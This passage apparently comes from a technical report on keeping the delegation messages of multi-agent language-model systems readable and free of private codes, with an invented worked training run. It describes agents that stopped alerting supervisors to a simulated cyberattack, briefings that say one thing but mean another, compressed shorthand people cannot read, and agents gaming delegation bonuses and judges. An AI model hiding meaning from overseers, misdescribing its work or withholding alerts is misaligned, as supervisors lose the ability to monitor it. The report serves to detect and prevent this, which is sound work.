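In this system, however, the reasoning can also act as a message, because any agent can read a teammate's full trace, which contains everything the teammate has read or written, including its reasoning. Agents did this often. In software teams with a lead, specialists read the lead's trace 15 times as often as another specialist's, and the CEO read the lead's trace 25 times as often as the others' traces. Clipped reasoning that helps a teammate can therefore earn reward, even if it is hard for people to follow.

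Trace reading also complicates the partner-swap test. A specialist may succeed with a vague briefing because it has found the missing details in the CEO's trace. If a developer gives a new receiver only the briefing, that receiver may fail even though the words have no private meaning. A fair test would first give the specialist and the new receiver the briefing with the trace, then the briefing alone.

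Supervisors also can't rely on the agents to report problems. In one of the safety tests, other agents pressed the trained agents to join a simulated cyberattack. The trained agents kept refusing, but the share of runs in which any of them alerted the people in charge fell from 77% at step 50 to 0% by the end of training. Without such alerts, reading the messages would be one of the few ways for supervisors to learn of an attack.

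### Which conditions each study tested

None of the three studies tested all four conditions for subtask structure on the same system.

| Condition | Jacob and colleagues | *Kimi K2.5* | Zarov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person can name the subtask | Built in, since people wrote all 500 instructions | Not reported | Partly, by checking labels for opening plans |
| The receiver does it | Tested for orders to build units | Only a completion rate, used as a reward | Individual examples |
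| Changing the message changes the work | Partly, with randomly chosen instructions | Not reported | Not reported |
| A new partner can use the same message | Not tested, since only the instructor changed | Not reported | Not reported |

The strategy game provides the most direct evidence, though its networks were tiny by current standards. Its partner test replaced the sender, which shows whether an executor still follows other people's usage. A delegating system also needs the partner-swap test, which replaces the receiver.

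K2.5's design gives some reason to expect the second and fourth conditions to hold. The frozen subinstances can't learn private meanings during the orchestrator's training, and another copy of the same checkpoint would respond the same way. But the orchestrator's messages might not work as well with an unrelated model or a person, because it may have learned the checkpoint's particular habits.

The studies also don't show which methods keep language most stable. Jacob and colleagues compared single-task with multitask training, but none of the three studies compared frozen subinstances, anchor data, wording rewards and paraphrasers on the same delegating language model. Comparing K2.5 with Avalon-M1 can't show which methods work best either, because the two systems have different base models, tasks and rewards.

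### What freezing costs

Frozen subinstances don't improve. If they often misread scorecards, the orchestrator may write more detailed briefings, which could also be easier for people to follow. But, as with unfamiliar partners, the orchestrator may duplicate work or delegate less. K2.5's reward for creating subinstances discourages it from delegating less, but only while the reward's weight is above zero.

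A developer could train the subinstances in separate phases, with the orchestrator frozen, but the order then matters. In the two-message game, starting from *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.6, training the instructor first brings *a* to 1, and training the executor afterwards brings *b* to 1. Starting with the executor brings both to 0, the reversed code. It is safer to train the less reliable side first while keeping the other fixed. Many short phases would behave more like joint training, so the developer should run the partner-swap test before each change of sides.

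Freezing the subinstances also doesn't train the orchestrator to write for people. An orchestrator with a token penalty could start writing compressed text like that in Zhu and colleagues' tests, which models can use but people struggle to read. Its frozen subinstances would still understand it.

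## Choosing and combining the methods: a worked training run

Nobody has compared these methods on the same delegating language model, so a developer has to choose by the resources each one requires, the fault it repairs and the tests that are failing. The example system here is invented, and its figures are illustrative. It answers purchasing questions, such as which of eight suppliers would charge least for 500 chairs with delivery. The orchestrator sends each of eight subinstances a 300-token briefing about one supplier. Each subinstance writes 20,000 tokens of searches and reasoning, then a 300-token report. All roles share one set of weights. The reward is 1 for naming the right supplier, minus a small penalty for every token written.

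Training takes 200 updates, each using 64 questions with eight attempts per question, for a total of 102,400 attempts. Each attempt uses 8 × 20,000 = 160,000 tokens of subtask work, so the run generates about 16.4 billion tokens.

### What each method adds

A paraphraser that rewrites all 16 messages generates 16 × 300 = 4,800 tokens, or 3% of the subtask work. Rewriting the subinstances' reasoning too would add 160,000 tokens, roughly doubling the number generated. The table gives the corresponding figures for the other methods, with minus signs for savings.

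| Method | Generated tokens per attempt | Tokens trained on per attempt | Extra models in memory | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Frozen subinstances | 0 | −160,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Outside receivers in 5% of attempts | 0 | −8,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Pretraining text, 5% as many tokens as the subtask work | 0 | +8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 example delegations, used four times | +200 | +800 | 0 | 250 |
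| Likelihood reward for messages | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Paraphraser for messages | +4,800 | 0 | 1 or more | 0 |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12,000 | +12,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained check on the division | +2,400 | +2,400 | 2 | 33 |
| Trained check on reports | +640,000 | +640,000 | 2 | 83 |

Several rows depend on assumptions:

- For each example delegation, a person spends 15 minutes writing a briefing and checking the work that the starting checkpoint does from it. Using 1,000 examples of about 20,600 tokens four times makes 82 million training tokens, or 0.5% of what reinforcement learning generates.
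- Iterated learning follows the proportions of the translation game, in which the student receiver trained for 300 updates per 4,000 of the teacher's.
- The check on reports needs five full-length rounds and 1,000 labels at five minutes each.
- The check on the division needs only eight extra briefings per attempt from a sneaky orchestrator, and no subinstance has to carry them out. People remove one briefing at a time from the example divisions and spend two minutes confirming each of the 1,000 gaps.

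Supervised training also used less compute than reinforcement learning in a real project that trained single models. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning and 327 for continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training combined.

Token counts are only a rough guide to time. According to *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token and a backward pass about four, so generating a token takes about two and training on it takes about six. By that count, freezing the subinstances would remove three quarters of the arithmetic on their text.

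Freezing a model would save much less time, because it still has to generate its text one token at a time. In single-model training, generation took 65–72% of each step in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026). In *History Rhymes* (2025), it took 84–91% with a limit of 16,000 tokens per response, and over 95% with limits of 32,000 or more. Freezing would therefore save at most about a third of the time for each step, and perhaps only a twentieth.

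Scoring text is faster than generating it. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) calls the time for reward models negligible because they need only a forward pass. A KL penalty takes longer because its reference model processes all 160,000 tokens instead of 4,800. *R³L* (2026) attributes reductions in rollout time of 15% in one setting and 33% in another to dropping the reference model's forward pass.

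One frozen copy of the starting checkpoint can serve as both the KL reference and an outside receiver. The partner-swap test then needs a different model, because the orchestrator has already trained with that copy.

### An order for the decisions

1. *Measure drift before changing anything.* Every 20 updates, the developer runs 200 held-out questions in four ways, pairing the trained receivers and a test receiver from another company with the orchestrator's briefings and with human-written ones. The human-written briefings show how much of any drop comes from skill. The test takes 800 attempts, or 8% of the 10,240 attempts in 20 updates. Testing first is a matter of judgement, but experiments show why task success alone is not enough. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026), small agents that invented their own signals succeeded 98% of the time with their training partners and 14% with partners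 from other runs. A good result early in training can also mislead, since Sullivan and Koller suggest that one of their models drifted less because it had learned less.

2. *Freeze the subinstances, or vary the tasks and receivers, if the task allows it.* These methods act on the receiver, where private meanings can form, and add no generated tokens. Small-network experiments and the two-message game support them, but no language-model experiment has shown that they keep briefings meaningful. *Kimi K2.5* and *E³-Orch* (2026) both train only the orchestrator, which shows that the design is practical. Freezing can lower performance, however. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) swapped trained and untrained models between the two roles and got the best results with trained models in both.

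3. *Add anchor data, starting with example delegations before reinforcement learning.* Some models need them to delegate at all. *SearchSwarm* (2026) gave an untrained research model a tool for calling subagents, and the model never used it. Lowe and colleagues found in small networks that supervision worked best when it came first. The idea that later practice on the examples will keep subtasks meaningful in a language model is a judgement.

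4. *Add one further method, chosen by the test that fails.* If people can't read the messages, the developer adds a wording reward. If a private meaning disappears when someone rewords the message, a paraphraser should help. If the meaning survives rewording, the developer needs more varied tasks or partners. This step rests mostly on judgement. Adding one method at a time makes it possible to tell which one helped.

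Anything else that adapts, such as a prompt, has to be frozen along with the weights. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), two frozen models from different companies developed a shared code because the experiment kept rewriting their prompts. A saved memory could presumably have the same effect. The developer should also use the frozen checkpoint for the subinstances in deployment. Wu and colleagues point out that using the updated weights in both roles would pair the orchestrator with subinstances it never trained with.

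### Warning signs and next steps

Rewards for delegation can cause problems. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), a bonus for the number of successful subtasks led agents to launch many easy, unnecessary subtasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes agents that pad their messages when a judge scores them, and judges that drift along with a writer from the same model family.

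| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models understand the messages but people don't | A token charge favors compressed text | Exempt messages from the charge, then reward readable wording |
| Messages read well, but a new receiver fails | Private meaning or missing information | Compare the receiver's work with the briefing, then reword the briefing |
| The private meaning disappears after rewording | The meaning is tied to an exact phrase | Add a paraphraser |
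| The private meaning survives rewording | The meaning is tied to the request itself | Vary tasks and receivers |
| The judge's score rises, but people understand no more | Padding, or a judge that shares the writer's habits | Lower the reward's weight and use an unrelated judge |
| Loss on the example briefings rises, but a new receiver copes | Outdated examples | Replace some examples with approved recent briefings |
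| Subtasks multiply and become easier | A bonus for the number of completed subtasks | Remove the bonus or reward the success rate |
| The orchestrator does more of the work itself | Receivers fail too often | Use more capable receivers |
| Every report is correct but the answer is wrong | A missing subtask | Check the division before work starts |

### Which methods work well together

A second method adds protection only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose two methods each miss 20% of private codes. If their misses are independent, only 4% get past both. But a KL penalty and a likelihood reward both depend on how probable a message is under a frozen model, so nearly 20% could get past both. Training on pretraining text largely repeats the same protection.

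Freezing the subinstances overlaps with changing partners. Once they are frozen, extra partners mainly stop the orchestrator from adapting to one checkpoint's quirks.

A wording reward keeps briefings readable, and varied receivers test whether those briefings work for a newcomer, so the two methods address different faults. A paraphraser can complement a wording reward, but only if the reward scores the original message, because otherwise the orchestrator gets credit for the paraphraser's prose. Supervised examples and iterated learning also complemented each other in the small translation game.

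Only the check on the division tests for missing subtasks. E³-Orch rewards plans that are well formed and executable, but such a plan can still leave out a necessary question.

### Update 60: the wording fails

The developer first tries freezing the subinstances. After 20 updates, success has risen only from 52% to 57%, because the frozen subinstances overlook volume discounts. The developer therefore restarts and trains both roles jointly, using a KL penalty and the 1,000 examples. In 5% of attempts, the starting checkpoint acts as the receiver. The grader can score only price questions, so the tasks can't vary yet.

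In the table, the excess gap is the drop in success with the test receiver minus the part due to skill. With 200 questions in each condition, an excess gap below about 13 points could be due to chance.

| Measure | Start | Update 60 | Update 140 | Update 160, after a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with trained receivers | 52% | 70% | 84% | 78% |
| Success with test receiver | 52% | 62% | 36% | 67% |
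| Skill gap, in points | 0 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Excess gap, in points | 0 | 1 | 36 | −1 |
| Perplexity of briefings | 12 | 44 | 13 | 12 |
| Briefings whose subtask people can name | 57 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 59 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

At update 60, a typical briefing begins "S3 500ch ttl+dlv−vd", which is a request for supplier 3's total price for 500 chairs, with delivery and after any volume discount. The test receiver interprets it correctly, so the code isn't private, but people can name the subtask in only 33 of 60 briefings.

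The token penalty is the likely cause of the shorthand. The messages have shrunk from 300 to 120 tokens, which saves 16 × 180 = 2,880 tokens, or 1.8% of the subtask work. This saving is too small to justify the loss of readability, so the developer exempts messages from the penalty. The developer also adds a likelihood reward for the original messages, capped at the average score of human-written briefings. A paraphraser would be a poor choice because a capable one could expand the shorthand correctly, so the orchestrator would keep writing it.

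Training continues from update 60 because the models have not developed any private meanings that need to be undone. By update 80, people can name the subtask in 57 of 60 briefings. The success rate is 69%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

### Update 140: the wording passes and the partner-swap test fails

At update 140, the briefings are fluent again and success has reached 84%. A typical briefing reads "Summarise supplier 3's returns policy." The trained subinstance opens the supplier's full terms, where the volume discounts are listed, and reports the discounted price. The test receiver summarises the returns policy, and success with it is only 36%.

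Schulz warns that penalizing incomprehensible text can encourage models to hide meaning in ordinary text. The wording reward may have contributed here, but one run isn't enough to tell.

Next, the developer rewords 50 of the briefings, for example as "What happens if we send the chairs back?" The trained subinstance still reports a price for 47 of them. A paraphraser would preserve the request and therefore its private meaning, so the developer changes the partners and tasks instead.

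The test results also indicate how often to use an outside receiver. The private code succeeds 84% of the time with trained receivers and 36% with the test receiver. Plain human-written requests succeed 78% and 66% of the time. If the starting checkpoint performs like the test receiver and takes part in a share *f* of attempts, the two kinds of briefing do equally well when

84 − 48*f* = 78 − 12*f*

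which gives *f* = 1/6, or about 17%. The existing 5% was too low. At 25%, plain requests succeed 75% of the time and the private code 72%, so the reward favors plain requests as long as the orchestrator can't tell which receiver it has.

The developer raises the share to 25% and restarts from update 100, where the excess gap was 2 points. At update 120 it was 9 points, which could have been chance. The restart discards 40 updates, or 20% of the planned run. Returning to a clean checkpoint is a judgement based on the two-message game, in which training tends to preserve a reversed meaning once both sides have learned it. People also spend 50 hours writing 300 questions and answers about returns policies, so that the phrase has to keep its ordinary meaning.

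### When to accept a lower score or stop

After the remaining 60 updates, the restarted run reaches update 160 and scores 78%, six points below the discarded checkpoint. The developer should accept the lower score, because the extra points depended on briefings that misdescribed the work. Anyone reading the log would have thought the system was comparing returns policies.

Schulz uses the term "monitorability tax" for the performance lost by keeping a model's reasoning readable. The size of this loss is hard to predict, since DeepSeek's language reward reduced performance only slightly, while the reported legibility tax was 20 points.

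The developer should therefore set limits before training, when there is no high score to give up. In this run, the limits might be that people can name the subtask in at least 55 of 60 briefings and that the excess gap stays below 13 points. The best checkpoint is then the one within these limits that has the highest task success. A restraint that lowers the score without improving any of the tests isn't worth keeping. If the restrained system does worse than a single agent with the same budget, the developer should use the single agent.

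Training can stop when success has not improved for three tests in a row with either the trained receivers or the test receiver. Joint training should also stop if the excess gap returns after the restart. The developer can then freeze the subinstances at the last checkpoint that passed and train only the orchestrator. If the system can place real orders, a failed test is a reason to pause immediately, because the people supervising it can no longer tell from the briefings what its subinstances are about to do.
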